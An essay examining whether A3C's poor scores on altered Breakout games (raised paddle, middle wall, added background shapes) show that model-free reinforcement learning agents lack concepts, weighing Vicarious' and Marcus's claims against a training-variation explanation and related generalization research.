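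In the draft, image-only A3C does almost as well as the Schema Network, but the text says, in the same words as the published version, that A3C has no preference and an average near zero. The entity channels hurt A3C in the draft but help it in the published version.

The Schema Network trained on 100,000 frames of a mini board in the draft, while the published table lists 200,000 frames for both methods. A3C's stated training is the same in both versions, so it is unclear why its scores changed. The researchers may have run the experiment again or corrected a mistake. If they ran it again, two sets of image-only agents with the same stated training differed by 9.75 points, slightly more than the published gap between image-only A3C and the Schema Network. If they corrected a mistake, the published figures stand, but the better A3C version is still only 4.22 points behind the Schema Network,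 less than one standard deviation. Either way, the comparison is weak evidence that A3C cannot learn what brick colours mean when they vary.

### Extra practice with a Progressive Network

The paper also compares the Schema Network with a Progressive Network, a method designed to carry skills from one game to another. The researcher trains a copy of A3C on the first game, freezes it, and adds a second copy, which learns the new game while receiving signals from inside the first. The second copy can thus use features that the first has learned, and the frozen weights preserve the old skill. Kansky and colleagues point out that the number of weights grows quadratically with the number of games.

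The Schema Network and the Progressive Network were each trained for 100,000 frames on the larger board without a wall, then for another 45,000 frames on Middle Wall. The Schema Network played Middle Wall well from the start and learned nothing further, because it already had all the rules it needed. The Progressive Network took considerable time to learn the new version.

This shows a practical advantage for the Schema Network, but it is less useful for judging what A3C had learned. A new copy of A3C has to be trained before it can play, so a slow start is expected even if the frozen copy contains useful knowledge. Kansky and colleagues did not include a comparison with an A3C agent trained on Middle Wall from scratch. If the Progressive Network had learned faster than that agent, it would have shown that something from ordinary Breakout carried over. The test also covers only Middle Wall,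 so it doesn't show how quickly A3C could have adjusted to a raised paddle.

### Space Invaders and Sokoban

Vicarious' table of Space Invaders scores includes A3C's score on the original game and scores for random play, both of which are missing for Breakout. The number after each average is the standard deviation, and the maximum score on the original game is 50.

| | A3C | Schema Network | Random play |
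|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 44.2 ± 11.60 | 46.5 ± 5.98 | −8.65 ± 12.21 |
| One alien | 6.94 ± 6.52 | 9.7 ± 4.21 | 7.45 ± 6.49 |
| Two aliens | 6.06 ± 9.68 | 10.7 ± 3.35 | 0.58 ± 13.17 |
| Bunkers 3% higher | 34.5 ± 17.64 | 45.4 ± 8.78 | −9.19 ± 12.77 |

Here A3C had clearly learned the game and played nearly as well as the Schema Network. With the bunkers raised, it kept 78 per cent of its score, or 83 per cent of its lead over random play. The 9.7-point drop is probably real. Vicarious ran 30 trials for the Schema Network's score on the original game, and if it also ran 30 for each A3C figure, the drop is about 2.5 times its standard error.

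A3C evidently tolerated some displacement of a fixed object, since an agent that could act sensibly only on screens it had seen before would have lost far more than this. But the bunkers are an easier test than the paddle, because the player does not control them and can often score without using them. A raised paddle changes the timing and height of every return. The contrast between the two games therefore fits the view that A3C's sensitivity depends on which object is displaced, but nobody can compare the size of the two losses without a standard Breakout score.

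Vicarious' text gives random play an average score of −9.8 with a deviation of 11.6, while the table has −8.65 and 12.21. This discrepancy is harmless, because averages from two batches of 30 random games would often differ by three points or so, and the text and table may come from separate batches. More surprisingly, random play improves from −8.65 to 7.45 when only one alien is left, probably because there are fewer bullets to run into. A3C's fall from 44.2 to 6.94 is therefore mostly due to there being fewer points to win. The lead over random play is more informative. With two aliens, it was about 5.5 points for A3C and about 10 for the Schema Network.

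Vicarious demonstrated the Schema Network on Sokoban but reported no scores. The small training layouts contained all the objects and interactions of the full game, and Vicarious designed one of the test layouts to be hard even for people. Vicarious argued that deep reinforcement learning tied to particular layouts could not solve new ones, but it gave no results for A3C on these puzzles, so the demonstrations add no evidence about A3C. It also did not report how many new layouts the Schema Network failed. The demonstrations do show that learned schemas can support long plans in a new layout.

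### The released games and attempts to repeat the test

Vicarious released the Breakout games, so other researchers can train their own agents and test them on the same variants. The documentation covers the games but not the A3C or Schema Network agents, and the paper does not give the size of the A3C network or its learning settings. So if a new A3C agent coped with Offset Paddle, researchers still would not know whether the original A3C agents failed because of too little training, unsuitable settings or some other problem.

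The release also includes a game with moving obstacles that does not appear in the published results. Kansky and colleagues mentioned it in their draft, where the Schema Network had 25 extra attributes for parts of the obstacles. They noted that the game required more training because its dynamics were new. The Schema Network's success without retraining thus depended on the rules staying the same while the layout changed.

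No one appears to have published a repeat of the A3C test on Vicarious' games. In the closest study, Gorodetskiy and colleagues compared their Delta Schema Network with DQN, but only on ordinary Breakout, where a single DQN run needed far more steps to reach the same performance. They did not try DQN on their two-ball version, so their study supports the claim that schemas transfer but does not test the claim about model-free agents.

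## What critics concluded and the rival explanation

Vicarious and the psychologist Gary Marcus took A3C's low scores as evidence that deep reinforcement learning does not learn concepts. Another explanation is that A3C scored poorly because the game it trained on never varied.

### From a low score to a missing concept

Vicarious set out its reasoning on its website in August 2017. The argument has four steps:

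1. An agent that understands cause and effect in Breakout should cope easily with a higher paddle or an extra wall.
2. A3C coped badly with both.
3. A3C therefore does not understand cause and effect in Breakout.
4. What it learned instead is a mapping from patterns of pixels to actions, and other deep reinforcement learning agents work the same way.

Vicarious concluded that the seemingly intelligent behaviour of such agents consists of "stimulus-response mappings that rely on brittle cues".

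The second step is weaker than it looks because Vicarious reported that A3C reached expert scores on the ordinary game but published no figure, so the size of the drop is unknown. But most of the disagreement is about the first step. An agent might have learned that the bar at the bottom of the screen sends the ball back up, but in a way that works only when the bar is on its usual row. Whether that counts as a concept of a paddle depends on how widely a concept has to apply. Vicarious held that a concept should cover changes that seem minor to people.

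The fourth step needs separate evidence, because a low score with a raised paddle shows that A3C's knowledge did not carry over to that game, but not what that knowledge was. Vicarious relied partly on the label "model-free", taking it to mean that the agent develops no predictive model of the world, but the label describes only the training method.

Kansky and colleagues wrote in their paper that the failure "comes as no surprise", because the policy A3C had learned for standard Breakout no longer applied to the variants. But a policy of getting the paddle under the ball still applies when the paddle is raised. They were assuming that A3C had learned something narrower, when the test was supposed to show whether it had.

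D. Scott Phoenix, a co-founder of Vicarious, went further in WIRED's *This New Atari-Playing AI Wants to Dethrone DeepMind* (2017), arguing that deep reinforcement learning agents are always reacting and can never set goals or plan. A3C does not simulate possible futures before it moves, but following the ball with the paddle takes no planning at any paddle height. A lack of planning therefore cannot by itself explain the low score on Offset Paddle.

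### Marcus's narrow claim and his broad one

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, used the Vicarious result to answer a widely circulated video about DQN, which credited the program with realising that digging a tunnel through the bricks is the best way to win. Marcus replied that the program had only learned "specific contingencies for particular scenarios", and cited A3C's trouble with the raised paddle and the mid-screen wall. He thought these tests made it misleading to credit deep reinforcement learning with concepts like wall or paddle. He called such claims "overattributions", a term from animal psychology.

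Vicarious's evidence doesn't quite match the video it was used to criticize. The video was about DQN, but Vicarious tested A3C. The wall in the video is also made of breakable bricks, while the one in Middle Wall is unbreakable. An agent could know a good deal about tunnelling through bricks and still not know how to get a ball around a wall it can't break.

Marcus's narrow claim is still right as a caution. Many different policies can play the ordinary game well, so good play does not establish that an agent has a concept of a wall. This does not depend on Vicarious's test. His further statement about what the system did learn is harder to support because it relies heavily on an experiment by one company, Vicarious, which wrote the games, trained the A3C agents and built the method that beat them. Marcus added that his own start-up, Geometric Intelligence, had found similar results with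 a slalom game, but he gave no figures.

He also qualified the success of Schema Networks, observing in a footnote that they handled several versions of Breakout but apparently lacked the generality of DeepMind's system across games. This was reasonable, since DQN had learned 49 games with the same settings, while Vicarious had to add new kinds of schema for Space Invaders.

Marcus argued that deep learning as a whole has no general solution to the problem of generalizing outside the "training space", by which he meant the region of possible inputs surrounding the training examples. He illustrated this with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to output whatever binary number they received, using only even numbers as training examples. The networks handled new even numbers but failed on odd ones, outputting 14, for example, when given 15.

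This example closely resembles the raised paddle. The training examples were all even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so two rules fit them: copy every digit, or copy every digit except the last, which is always 0. For 15, which is 1111, the second rule gives 1110, or 14. Ordinary training also cannot adjust the weights leading from an input that is always 0, because each adjustment is proportional to the input. Marcus saw a limitation of the networks, since people readily choose the first rule, but the digit the networks got wrong was the one that never varied in training.

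Marcus also wrote that convolution guarantees a solution to one class of such problems, in which an object only shifts position. Raising a paddle is such a shift, but the convolutional layers in a standard A3C network feed a fully connected layer that is sensitive to location.

Marcus's broad claim fits current systems poorly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) describes model-free agents as quite capable of generalizing across many tasks and environments, with increasing evidence that they learn implicit world models. This does not strictly refute Marcus, because broader training may have enlarged the training space without enabling agents to go beyond it.

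### Replies and later uses of the result

The published critics questioned Vicarious' method, Schema Networks, and said little about what A3C had learned. In 2017, WIRED quoted Chris Nicholson, head of the AI company Skymind, who wanted to see Schema Networks win at more than several versions of Breakout. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, doubted that the method would work for a robot that sees only part of its surroundings. He also objected to the phrase "intuitive physics" for a system that modelled only ball collisions in one game. These objections apply whether or not A3C understood Breakout.

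Marcus's article drew a sharper response. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich replied that deep learning "learns representations as well as mappings", according to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, agreed. This is relevant to Vicarious' fourth step because a network can use an internal representation of the ball and paddle to map pixels to actions. But Dietterich's example was machine translation, and neither he nor LeCun addressed the Breakout test.

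Other writers who took up the argument often made it more general. *Deep learning*, on the blog Thinking Complete, summarised Marcus as arguing that deep learning breaks when a task changes slightly, and that this shows it is not learning the underlying concepts. Its author still expected the next breakthroughs to come from neural networks. Tsimenidis (2020) wrote in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, a discussion of Marcus's article, that when networks have to extrapolate, "their failure is absolute". Melanie Mitchell's 2019 book on AI also repeats Marcus's point about "paddle" and "wall", according to the study guide SuperSummary. None of these retellings adds evidence about A3C.

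Other critics ran new experiments. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* altered Breakout's appearance and attributed the failures to overfitting. Vicarious had used the same term, which fits either explanation, since an agent can overfit because of how it learns, because its training was too uniform, or both. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, the most recent version of the critics' argument, concludes that agents select "the right actions for the wrong reasons". Its tests mostly simplify games or change their colours, so a lower score is hard to blame on added difficulty.

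### Two policies with the same reward

One policy for Breakout is to move the paddle under the ball. *Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning* (2018) used a rule of this kind to produce training examples for a network: go left if the ball is to the left of the paddle, go right if it is to the right, and stay put if it is directly above. The rule does not use the paddle's height.

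Another policy links screens to moves. For example, it presses left when the ball is at one spot and the paddle is at another on its usual row, and right when the ball is at a different spot. If this policy has the correct move for every screen $s$ that can occur in training, then $\pi_1(a|s) = \pi_2(a|s)$ on those screens and the two policies have the same expected return. The reward therefore doesn't favor either policy, and what A3C learns depends on the network's structure, its initial weights and the order in which it learns things.

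The network in the predicate-learning study shows how this could happen even without pixels. Its input was 24 numbers, the horizontal and vertical positions of the ball and two paddles over four frames. The correct move in Breakout depended only on horizontal positions, but the network also received the paddle's vertical position. That position never changed in Breakout, so a network trained only on that game could give it any weight, as long as the rest of the network compensated.

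A policy that stored whole screens would not play well. Even 36 bricks, each present or absent, can form almost 69 billion patterns, and although play reaches only a small share of them, an agent can't practise on each one separately. An agent that plays well on varied screens must therefore ignore much of the brick pattern, which is a kind of generalization. So the reactivity explanation is more plausible as a claim about small patterns, such as the positions of the ball and one end of the paddle.

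### How far an old aim misses

Between these two extremes is an agent that predicts where the ball will land but has learned to do so only for the old paddle height. Suppose it centres the paddle on the spot where the ball would have reached that height. If the paddle is higher by $\Delta h$ pixels, the ball meets its row earlier, at a horizontal distance from that spot of

$$d = \Delta h \tan\theta$$

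where $\theta$ is the angle between the ball's path and the vertical. A paddle of width $w$ still returns the ball if $d$ is no more than $w/2$. The table shows the outcome for a paddle raised by 3 pixels, treating the ball as a point.

| Angle from vertical | Distance $d$ | Paddle 5 pixels wide | 10 pixels wide | 15 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.7 | hit | hit | hit |
| 45° | 3.0 | miss | hit | hit |
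| 60° | 5.2 | miss | miss | hit |
| 70° | 8.2 | miss | miss | miss |

Vicarious' paddle consisted of 30 one-pixel parts. If these formed two rows, the paddle was 15 pixels wide, and an agent that aimed to meet the ball with the middle of the paddle would miss only balls travelling more than 68 degrees from the vertical. If they formed a single row, the agent would miss even fewer. So an agent that got into position early could have kept most of its score even if its aim was slightly wrong.

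An agent that moves its paddle into place at the last moment has less margin for error. Suppose the ball travels to the right at 45 degrees, falling one pixel per frame, while a 15-pixel paddle moves left at two pixels per frame. The paddle's centre is due to reach the ball's usual landing spot exactly when the ball does. If the paddle is raised by 3 pixels, the ball reaches the paddle's height three frames early and 3 pixels to the left of that spot, while the paddle's centre is still 6 pixels to the right of it. The ball gets past because it is 9 pixels from the paddle's centre, which is more than half the paddle's width.

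The speeds here are invented, and Vicarious did not say exactly how far it raised the paddle. But the arithmetic suggests that a slightly outdated aim alone would not ruin the play of an agent with a wide paddle and time to spare. If A3C did collapse, the raised paddle probably disrupted its choice of moves more directly. That could happen to an agent that only matches pictures to moves, or equally to one that compares the ball's position with the paddle's but locates the paddle using weights trained with it in only one row.

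### Choosing a policy without enough evidence

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give a formal account of what limited training leaves open. They start with everything the agent has experienced in training, $\mathcal{D}$, and consider all the environments $\mathcal{M}$ that are consistent with it. A probability distribution $P(\mathcal{M}|\mathcal{D})$ expresses how likely each one is. At test time, the agent faces one of these environments without knowing which. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP: a partially observed decision problem in which the hidden information is the identity of the environment. If the starting beliefs are sound, a policy's expected score at test time is its average over these possibilities:

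$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim P(\mathcal{M}|\mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right]$$

Suppose a Breakout test has an 80 per cent chance of using the usual paddle height and a 20 per cent chance of using a raised paddle. Two policies score 40 on the ordinary game, but with a raised paddle, one still scores 40 and the other scores 0. Their expected test scores are 40 and 32. Their training scores are identical, so an algorithm that maximises the training score cannot distinguish between them.

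Training can even favour a policy that does worse in new environments. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. With enough practice it reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so standard training teaches it to rely on maps. In a new zoo it may misread the map more than 5 per cent of the time, and would then do better by peeking. Breakout is a milder case, because an agent loses no reward in training by getting under the ball.

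Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy that is optimal for one possible environment can do arbitrarily badly at test time compared with the best policy for the whole range. They note an exception when a single policy is optimal in every possible environment, because the agent can follow it without knowing which environment it is in. For a raised paddle, getting under the ball comes close to being such a policy, because the paddle is visible at any height. A3C's failure was therefore not inevitable, but the training reward gave the agent no particular reason to find this policy.

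Their proposed remedy trains several policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing. In tests with four policies and 200 training levels per game, it clearly outperformed the model-free algorithm PPO on new levels in three of the four games. On ordinary Breakout, every sample would contain the same game, so the policies would have no differences between levels to learn from.

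### Causal models and unannounced changes

The critics' argument links adaptation to knowledge of causes, and a theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, seems to support it. They consider an agent that makes good decisions after many different changes to its environment. Good here means that its regret, the shortfall from the best possible expected result, is at most $\delta$:

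$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

Here $\sigma$ is the change, $U$ is the result the agent is meant to maximize, and $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best policy after the change. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments of the kind they study, the agent's policies for all such changes are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model. For small $\delta$, the errors in that model grow in proportion to $\delta$. In this sense, the agent must have learned the causal model. The changes include moving an object by a fixed amount, $v \mapsto v + k$, which describes a raised paddle well.

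In the main theorem, the agent's policy takes the change, $\sigma$, as an input. A3C received no such input when the paddle was raised, although the change was visible on the screen. Richens and Everitt show that one direction of the result still holds without this input. An agent that copes with unannounced changes must also have learned a causal model, because it would do just as well if it were given $\sigma$ and ignored it.

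Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a causal model is enough to work out a good policy for a given change, but the proof assumes that the change is known. An agent with a perfect causal model might still fail because it didn't notice that the paddle had moved. When the change is unannounced, neither result supports the critics' inference from A3C's failure to the absence of a causal model.

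The theorem also does not cover Breakout. It applies only to tasks where the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine the result, as when a classifier labels an image. In Breakout, the agent's moves determine where the ball goes. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended to tasks like Breakout. They also require the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, while Vicarious' tests changed only a few.

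*General agents contain world models* (2025) does cover environments in which actions have consequences, provided that the agent can observe everything relevant. It proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it can reliably achieve a sufficiently diverse set of goals, such as steering the environment into a chosen state. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, if an agent can achieve all goals of depth $n$, the error in the model recovered from it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where deeper goals require more planning. The A3C agent in Breakout has only one goal, a high score, so the theorem does not apply to it and leaves open whether it learned a model of the game.

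### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does in a particular test, from competence, the underlying ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies this distinction to machines and asks when an unhumanlike failure reveals a deep difference and when it is only superficial. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* attributes to Hu and Frank the related concern that the incidental demands of a test can hide an ability.

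A3C may have had such a hidden ability. Its network could have encoded the ball's path correctly and still chosen bad moves because it misjudged where the raised paddle was. Researchers could check by training a simple program to predict the ball's landing point from the network's internal activity, first on ordinary screens and then on screens with a raised paddle. If the predictions stayed accurate while the agent's play collapsed, the agent would have knowledge it failed to use. Without such evidence, a hidden ability is only a possibility, and the same claim could be used to explain away any failure.

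Kansky and colleagues wrote that humans have no trouble with the altered games, but they reported no human scores. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. People also come to Breakout with years of experience of balls and solid objects, so even if they played easily with a raised paddle, that would not show what can be learned from ordinary Breakout alone.

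### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations make the same prediction for the raised paddle, so other tests are needed to tell them apart. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes changing the actual state of the game from changing only how the agent perceives it. It also sorts states into three groups: those the agent reaches through its own play, those it could reach only by playing differently, and those that cannot occur in the original game. A raised paddle belongs in the last group, but a ball in an unusual place above a familiar paddle may belong in one of the first two.

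| Test after training | Reactivity explanation | Training-variation explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New colours or background, same game | Score falls | Score may fall if appearance never varied |
| New arrangements of features that did vary, such as ball position | Score falls as screens become less familiar | Score mostly holds up |
| Raised paddle, after training at one height | Score falls | Score may fall |
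| Paddle at an untried height, after training at many heights | Score falls | Score mostly holds up |

Changing the game's appearance is therefore a weak way to decide between the explanations, because colours and backgrounds are usually as constant in training as the paddle's height. New ball positions are more informative, as is varied training, provided researchers test the agent at a paddle height it has not practised.

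The training-variation explanation predicts only that scores may fall, because training without variation does not determine how an agent responds to a change. Some agents could learn a policy that works at other paddle heights, so agents with the same training and similar scores on the ordinary game could differ widely once the paddle moves. A researcher could test this by training many agents and reporting each one's score separately, which Vicarious did not do.

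Both explanations can also be true of the same agent. A3C may have learned little more than links between local pixel patterns and moves, and may have done so because nothing in its training penalised them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) traces shortcuts to both the opportunities in the training data and the way networks learn features. Critics can fairly point out that the Schema Network coped with a raised paddle after equally uniform training, but its inputs contained no screen coordinates that it could have come to depend on.

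The explanations conflict over whether A3C would learn a general rule if the paddle's height varied during training. The amount of variety matters. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that deep reinforcement learning generalizes well once simulated training is diverse enough. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that agents overfit to surprisingly large sets of training levels, and that good generalization takes far more levels than earlier studies had used. So an agent that failed after training at three or four paddle heights might only have needed more heights.

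## Breakout tests that change what the agent sees

Raising the paddle changes both how the screen looks and the row where the player has to meet the ball. Other researchers have changed only the look of Breakout, which shows how much an unfamiliar picture alone can lower an agent's score. In one test, adding a few green lines to the background cut an A3C agent's score from 302 points to 2.

Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise definition of such a change. They separate the true state of the game, $s$, from the image the agent receives, which an observation function $\Omega$ produces from $s$. A purely visual change replaces $\Omega_{\text{train}}$ with $\Omega_{\text{eval}}$ but leaves the rewards and the movement of objects as they were. The loss it causes is the visual generalization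 gap,

$$\Delta_{\text{vis}}(\pi) = \left|J_{\Omega_{\text{train}}}(\pi) - J_{\Omega_{\text{eval}}}(\pi)\right|$$

where $J$ is the policy's expected return. The best action in each state is the same before and after, so any gap comes from how the agent processes the picture. Offset Paddle and Middle Wall fall outside this definition because both change where the ball bounces.

### Shapes in the background

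In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Shani Gamrian and Yoav Goldberg trained an A3C agent on Atari Breakout until it passed 300 points, which took 43 million frames. The same setup can reach more than 400. They then tested the agent on four altered games. One added a brick-sized rectangle at a fixed place in the background, another added a square that moved between three places, a third added green lines across the background, and the fourth added diagonal lines on the left. None of these shapes affected the ball.

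The agent scored 3 with the rectangle, 2 with the green lines, and 0 with the moving square or the diagonals. These scores are about as bad as having no skill. In experiments by Farebrother and colleagues, an agent that repeated one action throughout averaged 2.3 points on ordinary Breakout. Each score appears to come from a single game, but an agent that normally scores about 300 is unlikely to fail four times in a row by bad luck.

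Gamrian and Goldberg concluded that the network does not necessarily learn the game's concepts and relies heavily on the images it receives. Their result also makes A3C's low score on Middle Wall harder to interpret. If a rectangle that the ball passes straight through can ruin the agent's play, the low score may be partly due to how the wall looks rather than difficulty in aiming around it.

They next fine-tuned the agent, continuing its training on the altered game. They compared four versions, which differed in whether the first three convolutional layers stayed frozen and which later layers restarted from random weights. Each ran for 60 million frames, with three repeats. None learned faster than a new network, and some learned more slowly. With the rectangle, new networks reliably passed 300 points, while the fine-tuned ones struggled to pass 200 in the same time. This might suggest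 that the original training produced nothing reusable.

### Redrawing the new game as the old one

To remedy the failure, Gamrian and Goldberg left the policy unchanged and put a second network in front of it, which redrew each frame of the altered game to look like the original. If $t$ is a frame of the altered game and $G$ is the redrawing network, the agent acts on $\pi(a|G(t);\theta)$ instead of $\pi(a|t;\theta)$, with the same weights $\theta$.

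The redrawing network is part of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The researchers had no pairs of frames showing the same moment in both games, so they ran an untrained agent in each game to collect two separate sets of frames and used UNIT, a method that can learn from unmatched sets. UNIT trains one network, $G_1$, to turn altered frames into original ones and another, $G_2$, to turn them back, requiring that $G_2(G_1(t)) = t$ for an altered frame $t$. This discourages $G_1$ from drawing a convincing Breakout screen with the ball in the wrong place, since $G_2$ would then have trouble recovering the altered frame.

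The table shows the agent's scores, including those from a separate comparison of UNIT with another method, CycleGAN.

| Altered game | No redrawing | UNIT, main test | UNIT, comparison | CycleGAN, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 3 | 362 | 399 | 26 |
| Moving square | 0 | 300 | 300 | 360 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 | 314 | 273 |
| Diagonals | 0 | 338 | 338 | 253 |

The redrawn scores are somewhat inflated. GAN training is unstable, so Gamrian and Goldberg saved many versions of the redrawing network, had the agent play with them, and kept the best score. In the comparison, they tried a version every 1,000 training steps, up to 500,000 steps. This selection may be why some scores exceed the agent's 302 on the original game. It also used scores from the altered game, even though the policy never trained on that game. But selection alone could not raise an agent's score from 3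 to 300 unless the agent could play some of the redrawn games well.

The A3C agent had therefore kept its skill at controlling the paddle, but the unfamiliar picture stopped it from using that skill. Fine-tuning must have failed for another reason. It may have failed because A3C learns only from its own play, so an agent that misreads the screen earns almost no reward to learn from.

The network that redrew the frames also often added, removed or smudged bricks, and it sometimes lost the ball. The agent still scored 300 or more, so it cannot have needed an exact match to a screen from its training. This counts against the strongest version of the reactivity explanation. It also fits the training-variation explanation, because the pattern of bricks changes constantly in ordinary play and the background never does.

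However, a weaker version of the reactivity explanation could still be true. The redrawn frames looked roughly like the training frames, so an agent that had only learned to link familiar local patterns to moves could have earned the same scores.

The remedy would also not work equally well on Vicarious' games. In Middle Wall, a network that redrew the screen as ordinary Breakout would erase the wall, so the agent could not aim around it. In Offset Paddle, the network would draw the paddle on its old row. The agent would then aim for that row, and the ball would seem to bounce off empty space just above the paddle. A wide paddle should still return most balls if the agent gets into position early. A high score would therefore suggest that A3C's main difficulty was recognising the raised paddle, so this test is worth running.

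Gamrian and Goldberg also tested their method on Road Fighter, a driving game whose later levels change more than the scenery. They trained an agent on the first level with A2C, a close relative of A3C. It scored over 10,000 there and 0 on each of the three later levels. Redrawing raised those scores to 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050. Some later roads are narrower or have sudden turns, which the agent had never practised. The redrawing network also turned bonus cars of various colours into red ones, which the agent avoided. They then trained new agents to imitate this imperfect play before learning by trial and error, and these agents scored over 10,000 on all three levels.

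### Hiding the bricks

DQN coped better with the hidden-brick mode that Farebrother and colleagues used, in which the bricks disappear from view. Hiding the bricks also removes information about where the remaining ones are, so the change is not quite purely visual.

The agents that averaged 43.4 points in this mode had averaged only 72.5 on ordinary Breakout, about 29 points more. Agents trained in the mode itself reached 67.6, so hiding the bricks makes the game only about 5 points harder for agents used to it. As a rough estimate, the other 24 points of the drop come from unfamiliarity.

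The agents kept 60 per cent of their score, whereas A3C lost nearly all of its score when a few lines were added to the background. One likely reason is that the ball leaves black space wherever it removes bricks in an ordinary game, so the number of visible bricks already varied in training, and a screen with none is an extreme case of that variation. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different algorithms and different alterations.

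Farebrother and colleagues also tested Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across lanes of traffic. Its modes change how the traffic behaves as well as how it looks. In the table, regularization means two techniques, explained below, that discourage overfitting. The last column gives the score for repeating the best single action, which is walking forward.

| Game and mode | Trained on ordinary game | Same, with regularization | Trained in this mode | One action repeated |
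|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, ordinary | 72.5 | 34.1 | 72.5 | 2.3 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
| Freeway, ordinary | 31.4 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 23.0 |
| Freeway, cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, faster and heavier traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Freeway, same traffic, collisions send the chicken back to the start | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |

In the two heavy-traffic modes, the agents trained on ordinary Freeway did worse than a chicken that just keeps walking. The researchers tested the agents every 500,000 frames during training and found that scores in these modes first rose and then fell, while play on the ordinary game kept improving. Practice on an unvarying game can therefore replace a policy that carries over to other modes with one that does not, in addition to leaving a general policy unrewarded.

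### Regularization and further training

The first of the two techniques, $\ell_2$ regularization, adds a penalty for large weights to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L^{\text{DQN}} + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

with $\lambda$ set to $10^{-4}$. The second, dropout, switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot depend on a few of them. Here it switched off 5 per cent of units in the convolutional layers and 10 per cent in the first fully connected layer.

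In Freeway, the two regularization methods together raised the scores in all three altered modes, though in heavy traffic the agents did only about as well as they would have by walking straight ahead. In Breakout, the methods lowered the hidden-brick score from 43.4 to 31.0 and the ordinary score from 72.5 to 34.1. The regularized agents therefore lost only 9 per cent of their points when the bricks were hidden, but they were much weaker players in the ordinary game and may have had less skill to lose.

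Regularization helped more when the agents went on to train with hidden bricks. After 50 million frames of this training, agents that had started with regularization averaged 96.1, compared with 69.1 for those that had started without it. New networks averaged 67.6 after 50 million frames and 55.2 after 100 million, so the advantage was not just due to more training. Without regularization, fine-tuning at first lowered the average, from 43.4 to 11.5 after 10 million frames. Gamrian and Goldberg's poor results with fine-tuning may therefore depend partly on how they trained the original agent.

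Farebrother and colleagues also tested which layers were worth keeping. Agents that kept only the regularized convolutional layers, with the rest reinitialized, averaged 63.7, no better than new networks. Also keeping the first fully connected layer raised the average to 89.1. Much of the reusable knowledge therefore seems to depend on a layer with separate weights for each screen position. Such a layer suits a game in which the paddle stays on its usual row, but it may not help when the paddle moves up.

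### Showing the agent only the objects

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) simplified the picture before training instead of repairing it afterward. Its method, OCCAM, finds the objects in each frame and blanks out everything else. Object masks keep each object's appearance, binary masks replace it with a white box, class masks give each type of object its own shade, and planes put each type in a separate black-and-white image. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents on ordinary grey images and on a list of object properties with no image.

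Three PPO agents for each kind of input trained on ordinary Breakout, then played it with some colours changed. The scores are averages over the middle half of the results.

| Input | Ordinary Breakout | All bricks red | Redder paddle and ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey image | 290 | 306 | 52 |
| Object masks | 324 | 315 | 171 |
| Binary masks | 360 | 347 | 349 |
| Class masks | 271 | 279 | 289 |
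| Planes | 380 | 374 | 374 |
| List of properties | 49 | 47 | 47 |

The agents with grey images saw the redder paddle and ball only as a change in brightness, yet they lost more than four fifths of their score. Making all the bricks red did not lower scores. The training-variation explanation predicts this difference, because ordinary bricks already come in several colours while the paddle and ball always look the same. But the same pattern could arise because an agent needs to locate the paddle and ball for every return and can often ignore the bricks.

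The binary masks, class masks and planes protected the agents from colour changes almost automatically. A white box stays white whatever colour the object is, so the agent's input barely changes and the agent doesn't need to have learned anything about colour.

The masks relied on OCAtari, a tool that finds the objects for the agent. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) describes it as reading objects from the emulator's memory, so a change of colour on the screen would not stop it from finding them.

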